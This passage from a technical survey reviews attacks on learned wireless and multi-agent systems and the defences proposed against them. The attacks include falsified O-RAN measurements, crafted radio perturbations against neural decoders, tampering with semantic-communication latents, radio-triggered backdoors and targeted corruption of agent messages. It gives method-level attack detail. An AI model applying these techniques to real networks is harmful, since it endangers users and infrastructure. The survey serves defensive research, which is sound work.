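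### Who can write to the database

All of these attacks through the database require write access. O-RAN's security rules require certificates, integrity checks on software packages, and limits on which data each xApp may use. Gajjar and colleagues argue that problems remain because an operator may grant too many permissions, a genuine supplier's software may contain malicious code, and most controllers don't monitor what an xApp does after installation. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) adds that O-RAN's own security working group noted that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation.

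The machine-learning model is only part of the problem, because a malicious xApp that can alter measurements can also defeat a hand-written rule. Suppose a rule reports a jammer whenever signal quality falls below 10 decibels. The xApp could replace a measurement of 5 with 15, and the rule would miss the jammer. This attack doesn't require a gradient. Using a model adds the risk that many small changes, each of which might pass a simple check on individual values, can together reverse its decision.

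An attacker whose xApp has permission to send control signals to the base station may not need to falsify data. The attacker in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* can do both. Altering another application's input is more useful to an attacker who lacks that permission or wants the other application to be blamed.

Giving most xApps read-only access to measurements would stop an xApp from carrying out this attack, whether or not the victim used machine learning. It would not work for an application that processes measurements for others, because it has to write its results somewhere. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) lists proposals for token-based authentication of xApps and for access control that traces what they do. It also describes an attack that uses the radio controller to send users' traffic along routes where it is lost, so the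 damage can be much worse than a slower connection.

False measurements can also come from outside the controller. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes attackers who impersonate a source of measurements or use many infected phones to report false values. Authentication could stop the impersonation but not the false reports, because the infected phones are legitimate participants. One proposed defence uses two xApps to assess each phone's risk and detect misbehaviour, and an rApp to manage the response. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) mentions the Rogue Cell attack, in which a dishonest operator alters measurements to distort the choice of which cell serves a phone.

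The model may also be compromised before the operator installs it. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), training a good reinforcement-learning xApp costs more than individual operators can sustain, so the market for ready-made ones is growing. A seller could add a backdoor that makes the xApp misallocate radio capacity when it receives a certain pattern of measurements. If infected phones could produce that pattern with real traffic, the attacker would not need write access or false reports. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes a run-time defence against backdoors in reinforcement-learning models. Run-time defence matters because a valid signature shows who supplied an xApp, but not how it will behave when the trigger appears.

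## Interference with learned signal encoding

The attacks on O-RAN's shared database changed stored measurements but not the radio signal. If neural networks encode and decode the signal itself, an attacker may need only a transmitter within range.

Suppose the repair service's phone has to send one of 16 messages, which is 4 bits. In an autoencoder link, an encoder network turns the message into a signal **x** made of seven complex numbers, each of which sets the strength and phase of the radio wave for a moment. The channel adds random noise **n**. A decoder network gives each of the 16 messages a probability and picks the most likely. Designers train the two networks together on random messages, adding simulated noise to the signals, so the encoder learns to produce 16 signals that the decoder can tell apart. The *block error rate* is the share of messages that the decoder gets wrong.

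An attacker transmits a further signal **p**, called a perturbation, so the receiver gets

**y** = **x** + **n** + **p**.

The attacker looks for the **p** that gives the highest block error rate while its power, ‖**p**‖², stays within a limit.

### One perturbation for every message

The usual gradient-based attacks need the correct answer to compute the loss. A radio attacker doesn't know which message a phone is about to send, and the signal reaches the receiver before anyone could work it out.

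A universal perturbation, like those Gajjar and colleagues used in O-RAN, avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't have to match **p** to a particular message. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) defines the search for one as maximising the average damage over random messages and noise. The attacker can simulate many transmissions in advance, average their gradients, and use that average to adjust the perturbation.

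A link without a neural network shows why a single perturbation can cause so many errors. Suppose a transmitter sends −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the receiver picks the value nearest to what arrives. Adding 1.2 turns −3 into −1.8, which the receiver reads as −1. Likewise, it reads −1 as 1, and 1 as 3. The receiver therefore misreads three of the four messages, although the attacker did not know which one would be sent. Random noise with the same average power would cause errors only about 30% of the time, because it is often too weak or pushes −3 or 3 outward, which is harmless.

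An attack that adds the same perturbation to every signal also threatens systems that don't use machine learning. A neural decoder may be more vulnerable, however, if training has left its decision boundaries unexpectedly close to some of the signals. A receiver could detect the shift by averaging many signals and then subtract it, though the attacker might avoid this by switching between several perturbations.

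### Jamming and a classical code

Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked a simulated link of the size described above. Their search starts with **p** = 0 and runs for ten rounds. Each round simulates a random message with random noise. If the decoder still gets the message right, the search looks for a small addition to **p** that makes the decoder fail, then scales the new **p** down if it exceeds the power limit.

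The resulting perturbations raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude, even at low power. At the same power, they also did more damage than ordinary jamming, in which the attacker transmits random noise.

This version of the attack needs the decoder's parameters and exact timing. Sadeghi and Larsson removed the need for the parameters by using a transfer attack between two networks with different designs. They relaxed the timing requirement by creating many perturbations, shifting each by a random amount, and keeping those that still caused the most errors. They then calculated the main direction these perturbations had in common and transmitted it. The attack still did more damage than jamming.

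They also tested a classical link that used BPSK, which sends each bit as one of two opposite values, and a Hamming code, which adds three check bits to every four data bits. The receiver compared the whole signal with all 16 valid sequences and picked the closest. Without interference, this link had roughly the same error rate as the autoencoder. When the interference had a quarter of the signal's power, the classical link made fewer errors than the autoencoder, and the crafted perturbation harmed it about as much as random noise did.

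However, Sadeghi and Larsson designed the perturbation for a neural decoder and didn't search for the one that would hurt the Hamming code most. The code's geometry gives some idea of what such a search could achieve. If the transmitter sends each bit as +1 or −1, the seven bits have a total energy of 7. Any two valid sequences differ in at least three bits, so they are at least 2√3 apart. The attacker has to push the signal half that distance, √3, which takes an energy of 3, or 43% of the signal's energy. A perturbation with 25% of the signal's energy can push it at most about three quarters of the required distance, and noise has to push it the rest of the way.

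The Hamming code is also vulnerable, because real links have noise, but an engineer can calculate its safety margin by hand. There is no equally simple calculation for the neural decoder. Because there are only 16 possible signals, a designer could keep the learned encoder and replace the neural decoder with a rule that picks the possible signal nearest to the received one. Comparing the two decoders would show how much of the weakness comes from the neural decoder.

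### Searching without gradients

*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient search with a genetic algorithm, the kind of search Ahmed and colleagues ran against TCP. The algorithm starts with 100 candidate perturbations, some random and some from a gradient attack, and runs for 250 rounds, scaling every candidate to the power limit.

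In one white-box test on a 16-message link, a perturbation with 63% of the signal's power caused a block error rate of about 20%, compared with 0.9% for jamming. On an 8-message link, a perturbation with 25% of the signal's power caused a block error rate of only about 0.1%, though this was still about a hundred times the 0.001% rate for jamming.

The algorithm can greatly overestimate its success. It tests each candidate perturbation only once per message, so it tends to select candidates that were helped by random noise. In one case, it estimated an error rate of 68%, but the rate was only 24% when Ho and colleagues tested the final perturbation on 16,000 new signals. Using ten noise samples per message reduced the estimate to 39%, but the final attack was no stronger and the search took six times as long.

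A perturbation built on one network also worked on four others. At a quarter of the signal's power, it raised the error rate from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.7%. That is a serious loss of reliability, but most messages still got through.

Ho and colleagues then searched for perturbations on several substitute networks at once and combined the results into one. The attacker knew the number of bits, the length of the signal and the type of channel, but couldn't query the target. The table compares this method with an older transfer attack that, like Sadeghi and Larsson's, allows for random shifts. The columns show the energy per bit relative to the noise, with cleaner links towards the right.

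| Attack | Substitute networks | Block error rate at 4 dB | At 10 dB | At 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack | 4 | 9.6% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Genetic algorithm | 4 | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Older attack | 14 | 12.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 14 | 12.5% | 2.9% | 1.2% |

The number of substitutes generally mattered more than the algorithm. With 14 substitutes, the genetic algorithm caused twice the error rate of the older attack on the cleanest link but almost the same rate at 4 dB. An attacker can train substitutes privately, so keeping the real decoder's parameters secret gives limited protection. These tests didn't include a classical code, so they show that learned links are vulnerable but not that they are more vulnerable than other links.

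### Training the decoder against an attacker

Designers can use adversarial training on a radio link, as Chiejina and colleagues did on jamming detectors. But Sadeghi and Larsson warned that an attacker could use a different kind of perturbation, or design a new one for the retrained network. The extra training can also make the link perform worse when nobody is attacking it.

Dong, Wang and Yao (2021), in *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability*, tried to address both problems by training a second network as the attacker. This network, G, receives the transmitted signal and produces a perturbation. The decoder, D, has to recover the message *s* with and without it. In simplified form, the two networks compete over

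ℓ(D(**y**), s) + ℓ(D(**y** + εG(**x**)), s),

where ℓ is the loss, **y** is the received signal before the attack, and ε, set to 0.2, scales the perturbation. The decoder tries to make the sum small and the attacking network tries to make the second term large. As the decoder learns to handle one kind of perturbation, the attacking network looks for another.

In the white-box tests, this method protected the link about as well as ordinary adversarial training, which had used the same kind of perturbation. In the black-box tests, where the perturbations came from a different network, ordinary adversarial training failed, but Dong and colleagues' link performed almost as well as it did without an attack. The link also still performed well on clean signals.

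Dong and colleagues report that their learned link outperformed a classical one both with and without an attack. But their classical receiver decided each bit separately before correcting errors, which discards information about how certain each decision was. Sadeghi and Larsson used the stronger method of comparing the whole signal with every valid sequence, and their classical link matched an ordinary autoencoder when there was no attack. Part of the advantage Dong and colleagues report may therefore come from using a weak classical receiver for comparison.

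The tests used only the gradient-based attack from 2019, so they don't show how the defence would perform against a more thorough search. Ho and colleagues' genetic algorithm would be a good test, but they didn't try it on a link trained this way.

### Messages that decode to another meaning

In the autoencoder link, a successful attack makes the receiver pick the wrong one of 16 messages. Ordinary networks guard against such errors by adding a checksum to larger blocks of data and resending any block whose checksum doesn't match.

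Semantic communication makes errors harder to notice, because the received picture normally differs somewhat from the one sent. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* that the meaning can be wrong even when packet delivery and bit error rates look acceptable. They consider encryption, authentication and error correction necessary but not sufficient.

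*Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (Xi and Zhu, 2025) studies an attacker on the communication path who can read and replace the latent representation. Xi and Zhu assume that all devices share a public encoder and decoder, much as they share image formats today. Random changes to the latent representation usually produce a blurred or distorted picture, which would alert the recipient, so the attacker has to find changes that produce another plausible image.

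One of their attacks uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit the latent representation according to a written description such as "A photo of a tiger". The other doesn't need an image generator. The attacker decodes the latent representation **z** into a picture and uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how far the picture is from the description. CLIP turns the picture and the description into vectors, **e**ₓ and **e**ₜ, and the attacker repeatedly applies

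L = 1 − cos(**e**ₓ, **e**ₜ), **z** ← **z** − η∇L,

where η is a small step size. Each step changes **z** so that the decoded picture fits the description slightly better. The attacker then sends the altered **z** to the receiver, whose decoder works normally.

Xi and Zhu tried the gradient attack on four image encoders and the diffusion attack on several descriptions. The example pictures show convincing tigers, dogs, ships and apples, but Xi and Zhu give no success rate. They also say the altered representations would be difficult to detect, but they don't report how often a detector would catch them, and they didn't test a defence.

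The attack is similar to replacing an ordinary image file in transit, and the same protection would work. Because Xi and Zhu simulated an error-free digital link, the phone could add a cryptographic authentication code to the latent representation, and the receiver would reject any altered copy unless the attacker had the key.

Authentication is harder when the phone transmits the latent representation directly as signal strengths. *Deep joint source-channel coding*, or DeepJSCC, does this, using one pair of networks to compress the picture and protect it from noise. The received numbers always differ slightly from the ones the phone sent, so an exact cryptographic check would reject every message. A looser check would have to separate harmless noise from a small malicious change. But a nearby transmitter adds to the signal and can't easily replace it, so Xi and Zhu's attacks fit a compromised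 relay better than a nearby transmitter.

### A backdoor that a radio signal triggers

*Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which two phones send pictures at the same time on the same channel. The receiver gets the sum of their signals and uses separate neural networks to reconstruct each picture and assign it to one of ten categories.

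The attacker transmits a fixed, random-looking waveform during some training steps. In those steps, the training program replaces the correct category for the second phone's picture with the attacker's choice. The receiver learns to give that category for the second phone's picture whenever the waveform is present. The first phone's categories stay correct, so its decoder doesn't learn the connection.

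The attack worked across a wide range of trigger strengths and poisoning rates, though less well when the trigger was weak or rarely appeared in training. The receiver put the first phone's pictures in the attacker's category only about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories. Average accuracy across both phones was 0.07% lower than in an unattacked system, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

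An attacker could not carry out the whole attack with only a transmitter outside the building. The transmitter could add the waveform during training, but the attacker also has to change the training labels. The attacker therefore needs access to the training process or its data, or a supplier who provides a receiver with the backdoor already in it. Once the receiver is in use, the attacker needs only a radio to trigger the backdoor.

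The trigger has to line up in time with the phones' signals. When its timing differed between training and use, the attack's success rate dropped to about the level of guessing. Sagduyu and colleagues then varied the timing at random during training. With the trigger at a tenth of the signal's power and appearing in 10% of training steps, the attack kept 94.6% of its original success rate with five possible timing offsets and 91.5% with ten.

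Their defence adds waveforms similar to the attacker's during training but keeps the correct labels, so the receiver learns to ignore them. This cut the attack's success to near the level of guessing without lowering average accuracy. The defender doesn't need the attacker's exact waveform, but both sides used the same kind of random waveform in these tests, so one with a different structure might still work.

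Because the attack leaves the reconstructed picture largely unchanged, the receiver might also detect it by running an independent classifier on the picture and comparing the result with the category from the radio decoder. For the repair service, a clear photo of a cracked hose labeled "no fault" would raise an alarm. Sagduyu and colleagues didn't test this check, and it would use more computing power.

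### When learned encoding resists attack better

In contrast to Sadeghi and Larsson's result, the best comparison of semantic and classical links found the semantic link harder to attack. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gave both links the same bandwidth, power and channel, designed a separate attack for each, and measured the least power an attacker needs to distort the output by a given amount. Attacking the semantic system required up to 14 to 16 times as much power as attacking the classical one.

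The tests covered pictures and the channel-state reports that phones send to a base station. The classical system compressed the data and then protected them with an LDPC code, an error-correcting code made of many small, overlapping checks. The attack on this code targets groups of bits that the checks protect poorly. If the code fails, the errors can ruin the compressed file. The attack on DeepJSCC follows the gradient of its decoder.

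The explanation lies in how DeepJSCC learns. Training with random noise encourages a smooth decoder, whose output changes little when its input changes slightly. If a change in the input can grow by at most a factor of *G* in the output, the required attack power ρ satisfies approximately

ρ ≥ (√D₁ − √D₀)² / G²,

where D₀ is the average squared error without an attack and D₁ is the error the attacker wants. For example, to raise the error from 4 to 25 when *G* = 2, the attacker needs a power of at least (5 − 2)²/4 = 2.25. Halving *G* to 1 raises this minimum to 9.

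Smoothness helps less when the receiver has to choose a category instead of reconstructing a picture, which can change gradually. A small change to the signal may be enough to switch the label if the signal is already close to the boundary between two categories. This may be one reason why the 16-message autoencoder did badly while DeepJSCC did well. The two were also compared with different classical systems, and Sadeghi and Larsson didn't look for the worst attack on the classical system they used.

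Average squared error is also an incomplete measure of harm. Changing a few pixels could hide a crack in a hose while barely affecting the average. When a classical link fails badly, it can detect the failure with its checksum and request the photo again, whereas a semantic link might deliver the wrong picture without warning. Zhang, Shao and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the assumption that learned encoding is always more fragile, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could change a picture's meaning.

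*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) cautions that a system that resists random noise may not resist a deliberately optimised perturbation. Its design therefore adds explicit protection for the transmitted latent representation and the reconstructed image, without increasing channel use. Training with noise may be a useful start, but a designer would still need to test the finished system against a dedicated attack.

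### From simulation to a real radio link

The equation **y** = **x** + **n** + **p** assumes that the attacker's signal arrives exactly as planned. On a real link, walls and distance change its strength and phase. At 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, the wavelength is about 8.6 centimetres, so lengthening the path from attacker to receiver by about 4 centimetres reverses the sign of **p** on arrival. An attack from a fixed transmitter is easier against a fixed base station than against a phone in someone's hand.

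Most research has not modelled the channel between attacker and receiver. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 earlier studies, of which only four did. In Jiang and colleagues' own attack, a neural network adapts the perturbation to that channel. Several attackers work at once, and another network controls their power to reduce stray interference that might reveal them. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the attackers' signals are synchronised with the link and that the attackers have much of the information that would be hard to get in practice.

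The attacker also needs precise timing. If a link sends 10 million symbols per second, each symbol lasts 0.1 microseconds, during which a radio wave travels 30 metres. An attacker who misjudges a distance by 30 metres is therefore off by a whole symbol. Perturbations that still work when shifted in time reduce this problem.

Ho and colleagues simulated several of these difficulties, including signal fading, timing errors, small frequency differences and poor estimates of the channel. They compared each attacked link with an unattacked one under the same conditions, because fading causes errors by itself. The attack added errors in all these conditions, but its effect was much smaller when the attacker's signal lost a lot of power on the way.

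Transmit power is less of an obstacle. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so if an attacker twice as far from the base station as the phone transmits at the same power, the attacker's signal arrives at a quarter of the phone's strength. Sadeghi and Larsson compared the autoencoder with the Hamming code at this level. Anyone with such a transmitter could also jam the link with noise, which requires no knowledge of the model, so the extra work of attacking the model makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants to do more damage with limited power or avoid detection.

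None of these experiments used radio hardware, and the simulated autoencoders were very small. A decoder that assigns a probability to every possible message can handle 16 messages, but with 100-bit messages there would be about 10³⁰ possibilities. Practical designs are likely to use neural networks for only part of the encoding and decoding. Deep-OFDM, for instance, keeps a conventional error-correcting code around its learned encoder. If an attack made the neural network decode 8% of small blocks incorrectly, that outer code might correct many of the errors, so that users lost much less data than the published block error rates suggest.

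## Malicious messages among cooperating learned agents

In an autoencoder link, designers fix the set of messages, and training only determines which signal represents each one. Cooperating agents can also learn what information to send one another. An agent here is a program, such as the software that drives a vehicle, that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions. Its messages are lists of numbers, unlike the text or stored internal values that language models can pass to one another.

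Suppose the repair service runs self-driving vans. One van approaches a junction where a parked lorry hides a cyclist from it. A second van, in the side street, can see the cyclist. Both vans drive more safely if they share what they see, but the first van then depends on a message it can't easily check.

### How agents develop a private code

*Multi-agent reinforcement learning* trains several agents at once, often with a shared reward. Designers can let the agents communicate by giving each one an extra output and feeding its numbers to the other agents as an extra input. The agents learn what to send without being told, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward.

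For example, one agent, the sender, might see whether a target is on the left or the right and send a single number to another agent, the receiver, which has to move towards the target without seeing it. Both get a reward if the receiver goes the correct way. At first, the sender's random parameters might produce 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right, and the receiver might go left slightly more often when the number is higher. Training strengthens this small advantage until the sender produces something like 1 for left and −1 for right. With different random parameters, the agents could have learned the opposite code and earned the same reward.

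Longer messages allow far more codes. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* that reordering a message's channels, the separate layers of numbers within it, does not change the information it carries. Two networks with the same design, data and training schedule can therefore develop different codes, and a different random seed may be enough to cause this.

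A receiver can check messages that follow a fixed format. If the vans report a cyclist's position and speed, an engineer can write a rule that rejects a speed of 400 kilometres per hour. Nobody can write such a rule for the 37th number in a learned message, because no specification defines what the number means. The receiver could reject numbers outside the range that appeared in training, but an attacker can stay within that range. Checks on a fixed format offer only partial protection, however, because an attacker can also report an imaginary cyclist in a valid message.

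### Altered messages and compromised senders

As with other traffic, authentication lets a receiver reject messages altered in transit, but not false messages from an agent that an attacker has taken over.

A compromised agent normally controls only its own messages, while an attacker on the communication path may be able to alter messages from several honest agents. Either attacker can leave the senders' visible behaviour unchanged. Sun, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) that this makes an attack through messages harder to trace than one in which an agent acts strangely.

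Many experiments only change the numbers that reach the receiver, so their results apply to both attackers.

### Vehicles that share features

Tu and colleagues attacked a system in which vehicles cooperate to detect objects. Each vehicle scans its surroundings with lidar, a laser scanner, and runs the scan *x* through F, the first part of a neural network. The result is a *feature map*, a grid of latent representations that covers the ground as seen from above. The vehicle broadcasts this map, m = F(x). A receiving vehicle aligns all the maps with its own position, combines them, and runs the result through G, the second part of the network, which draws boxes around the objects it detects.

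The attacker sends m + δ in place of m. No number in δ may be larger than ε = 0.1, which keeps the altered map close to the original. In simplified form, the attacker solves

minimise Σ ℓ(z′, z), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where z is one of the receiver's proposed boxes without the attack, z′ is the same box with it, and the sum runs over all the boxes. The loss ℓ is designed to fall when the receiver becomes less confident about an object, puts its box in the wrong place, or becomes more confident about an object where it had seen only background. The attacker compares the result with the receiver's original output and so doesn't need to know where the objects really are.

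The lidar takes ten scans a second, which leaves little time for a search. But consecutive scans are similar, so the attacker can start from the previous perturbation and improve it with a single gradient step. Starting from scratch for each scan made the attack much weaker.

The table gives the receiver's average precision, a score out of 100 that is high only if the receiver finds most objects and reports few false ones. Each group included one attacker, who knew the model's parameters. The vehicles either averaged their maps directly or combined them with a graph neural network that used an average or a median.

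| Method of combining maps | 2 vehicles: normal, attacked | 4 vehicles: normal, attacked | 6 vehicles: normal, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 82, 1 | 89, 13 | 92, 42 |
| Graph network with average | 82, 8 | 90, 52 | 93, 76 |
| Graph network with median | 82, 13 | 87, 68 | 91, 86 |

Random noise within the same limit had no effect on detection, so the damage depends on the attacker finding the right direction for the change. Additional honest vehicles dilute the attack. In a simple average, a perturbation of 0.1 shifts the result by 0.05 with two vehicles but by less than 0.02 with six. Still, six vehicles that included one attacker scored 76 with the graph network and average, below the 82 for two honest vehicles. The median protects better because one extreme value among six can't move it far, but it discards information and lowers the normal score by 2 or 3 points in the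 larger groups.

Adversarial training worked well in these tests. A receiver trained against one attacker among four vehicles scored 90 with or without that attacker. It scored only 75 against three attackers, while a receiver trained against three scored at least 88 however many attackers there were. But the attacks used in training had the same form and size limit as those used in testing. In other tasks, where the attacker could change a few messages by any amount, Sun and colleagues found that adversarial training protected no better than ordinary training.

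Vehicles could instead exchange lists of detected objects in a fixed format. A malicious van could add a false cyclist to its list or omit a real one, but the omission wouldn't remove the cyclist from another van's list. In a combined feature map, one sender's perturbation can hide an object that the other vehicles have seen. Learned messages plausibly add attack surface in this way, although Tu and colleagues didn't compare the two designs. Their lidar data came from a simulator that used real recordings to work out what other vehicles in the scene would have seen.

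### Why a substitute model is not enough

Transfer attacks on image classifiers often work because the attacker's model and the target take the same pixels as input. A substitute for a vehicle's network learns its own message encoding, so a perturbation designed for that encoding has little effect on the real receiver. Tu and colleagues found that an ordinary transfer attack with two vehicles lowered the score only from 82.2 to 81.3, although the substitute had the same design and training data as the target. In a second simulated task, where drones viewed objects on a table from several sides, the score fell from 66.3 to 66.2.

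The attack improved when the attacker could eavesdrop on real messages. The attacker doesn't have the scans that produced those messages, so the substitute can't learn by matching each scan to its message. Tu and colleagues instead trained a third network to distinguish real messages from the substitute's, and trained the substitute to produce messages that this network would classify as real. This brought the substitute's encoding closer to the real one. The score under attack fell to 72.5 for the vehicles and 42.6 for the drones, still far above the white-box results of 8 and less than 1.

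Encrypting the messages would keep an outsider from collecting them, but not an attacker who owns one of the vehicles, because that vehicle has to decrypt the messages to use them. Vehicles in the same fleet also have to encode messages in a way the others can understand, and the simplest way to ensure this is to install the same network in all of them, as Tu and colleagues assume. Someone who extracts the network from one vehicle then has white-box knowledge of the whole fleet.

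### Choosing the message and the moment

An attacker who can alter only a few messages might do more damage by picking them carefully. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, study a white-box attacker on the network path who alters messages on their way to one agent. The attacker calculates how sensitive the receiving agent *i* is to each number in the message from agent *j*, and adds up the sizes:

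P(i, j) = Σ |∂L/∂m|,

where L is the loss and the sum runs over the numbers *m* in that message. If three messages have totals of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, the attacker alters the one with 1.5. The attacker also targets the agent with the highest total over its most sensitive messages, and attacks only at moments when that total exceeds a threshold.

The usual loss rewards any change in the agent's action. A changed action may do little harm, since a van that turns left instead of right may still arrive on time. Standen and colleagues therefore tried one loss that pushes the agent towards the action it rates worst, and another that gives more weight to actions it rates lower.

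They tested the attack in three kinds of simulated game, in which agents had to reach a location, hunt prey together or cross junctions without colliding. In some versions the agents sent one another their raw observations. In others the agents used RIAL, a method in which each agent learns to choose from a fixed set of messages, four in these tests, as if sending a message were another action. Five games, two ways of communicating and three attack rates gave 30 scenarios.

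The 30 examples compare choosing messages by their gradient with choosing them at random, using the same loss function. A lower reward means more damage. Choosing by gradient did about as well as random choice or better in 29 of the examples, though the two were often close.

| Scenario | Steps attacked | Reward without attack | Random message | Message with highest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
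| Small junction, raw observations | About 50% | −1.3 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| Large junction, raw observations | About 25% | −28.2 | −164.2 | −169.8 |
| Hunt with diagonal moves, raw observations | About 75% | 35.6 | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Hunt with diagonal moves, RIAL | About 75% | 35.5 | 33.7 | 29.7 |

At the large junction, where up to 20 cars exchange observations, altering almost any message did great harm, so choosing one carefully added little. The loss function mattered much more. With about half the steps attacked, the usual loss lowered the reward only to about −31, while the two new losses lowered it below −200. Together, the methods for choosing the message, victim, moment and loss made the attack more effective in half of the scenarios.

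At the large junction, the gradient-based attacks changed the agent's action in 99% of attacked steps when agents shared raw observations, but in at most 2% when they used RIAL. This doesn't show that learned messages are safer in general, because the RIAL messages contained only two numbers each and the agents may have relied on them less.

A small set of messages also allows a simple defence, which Standen and colleagues suggested but didn't test. The receiver could round whatever arrives to the nearest valid message. The valid messages include (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart, while the attacker could move a message by at most 1, so rounding would undo the attack. To succeed, the attacker would have to replace one valid message with another.

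Some of the attacks helped the team. In the game about reaching a location, altering raw observations in a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.6 to about 2 in several tests. Standen and colleagues think the agents had settled into a mediocre strategy and that forcing them to change actions sometimes improved on it. An attacker who relies on the agents' ratings of their actions can therefore misjudge which actions will lower the team's reward.

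Authentication would stop this attacker from altering other agents' messages. A compromised agent could still use the gradient to decide whom to mislead and when, but it would need to know or guess what the victim is observing.

### Filtering and repairing messages

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the sender itself is compromised. The malicious agent acts normally and computes its normal message, then adds a change chosen by a separate network. That network is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the team's, with a penalty for straying too far from the normal message. Training doesn't require the other agents' parameters, but it does require many runs against the team.

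In a hunting game, the trained attack cut the team's total reward by 40% in one version and 33% in another. Before training, the attack's changes were essentially random and had no obvious effect.

The defence is a filter with two parts. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a reconstructor tries to restore the original content of flagged messages. Designers can train both because they run the attack themselves and so have the original and altered versions of each message. They train the reconstructor to preserve unaltered messages too, so that a false alarm does less harm.

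The filter brought the reward in the hunting game back close to its normal level. In an easy junction game, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and recovered to 96.4% with the filter. In a harder junction game, it fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and recovered to 93.2%. That recovery is uncertain because the last figure has a margin of about ±8 points. The filter worked poorly when Xue and colleagues disabled either of its parts.

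They then kept the filter fixed and retrained the attacker. The reward in the hunting game fell by about 30% and 20% in the two versions. A filter trained against one attacker may therefore offer limited protection against another.

Xue and colleagues trained a collection of attackers and filters in turns. Each new attacker learns to beat the current mixture of filters, and each new filter learns to resist the current mixture of attackers. After every round, a program calculates how often to use each filter to maximize the team's reward against the most damaging attacker trained so far. With one attacker, the mixture of filters raised the team's expected reward over that of a single filter by 2% and 11% in the hunting game, and by 8% and 9% in two combat scenarios. These gains are modest, and an attacker outside the collection could still find a weakness.

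Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) object in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* that repairing messages isn't very practical. A useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know, and an attacker can replace it entirely. If the second van's message contains nothing about the cyclist, no reconstructor can recover the cyclist from it. Xue and colleagues tested attacks that were penalized for large changes, so the altered messages probably kept traces of the originals.

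### Giving doubtful messages less weight

Yu and colleagues propose that the receiver compare each message with its own observations and memory. An agent that has searched a location and found nothing has good reason to doubt a message that places the target there.

The receiver starts with a list of scores **b**, one for each possible action, based only on what it knows itself. It turns each message *j* into another list of scores **u**ⱼ, and a separate network estimates the message's reliability wⱼ, between 0 and 1. The total is

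**v** = **b** + Σ wⱼ**u**ⱼ,

and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score in **v**.

Suppose a van has to choose between waiting and going, and its own scores are 1 for waiting and 0 for going. An honest message adds 1 to the score for waiting, and a malicious one adds 4 to the score for going. If both messages have a weight of 1, the totals are 2 for waiting and 4 for going, and the van goes with a probability of 88%. If the malicious message has a weight of only 0.1, the total for going is 0.4, and the probability drops to 17%.

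To train the reliability network, Yu and colleagues replaced a third of the messages with random ones and altered another third with a gradient attack. They labelled a message reliable if it gave the agent's best action a higher score than the average action. The label therefore measures whether a message is useful, so an altered message still counts as reliable if it points to the best action.

They tested teams of five agents on three tasks, against four kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training. Their method performed best overall, ahead of adversarial training and Sun and colleagues' method. A perfect reliability estimate, which is possible only in a simulation, gave even better results, so the network's mistakes did reduce performance.

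The method is weakest when a message contains information that no other agent has. In one task, each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs another agent to collect it, and that other agent has nothing to compare the message with. Likewise, the van behind the lorry most needs the message about the cyclist when it can't see the cyclist itself. An attacker who knows how the reliability network works could also look for messages that get a high weight and still favour a bad action.

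### Deciding from many subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues' method has *certified robustness*, a proof that an output stays correct, or within bounds, for every attack in a defined class. This class includes any change, however large, to at most C of the n messages an agent receives. The agent doesn't need to know which messages are malicious.

During training, the agent acts on only *k* randomly chosen messages at a time. After training, it runs the network on every possible subset of *k* messages to get a proposed action from each. If the actions are distinct options, such as stop and go, it takes the most common one. If they are quantities, such as a speed, it takes the median.

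A subset is clean if it contains no malicious message. For the median, the guarantee holds when more than half of the subsets are clean:

(n − C choose k) > ½ (n choose k).

Suppose a van receives 8 messages, of which 3 are malicious. With subsets of one message, 5 of the 8 subsets are clean, so the condition holds. With subsets of two, both messages must be clean, which is true of (5 × 4)/2 = 10 of the (8 × 7)/2 = 28 pairs, so the condition fails.

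The clean majority then limits how far the attacker can shift the result. If the five honest messages lead to proposed speeds of 40, 42, 45, 47 and 50 kilometres per hour, and the three malicious ones all lead to 200, the average is 103. The median is 48.5, which is within the range of the honest proposals and would stay the same if the false values were larger.

When the subsets vote, the winning action must instead get more votes than there are subsets containing a malicious message. This guarantees that at least one clean subset voted for it. The table shows both conditions for 8 messages.

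| Malicious messages | Subset size | Clean subsets | Guarantee for the median | Votes needed to guarantee the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 of 8 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 of 28 | Yes | 14 |
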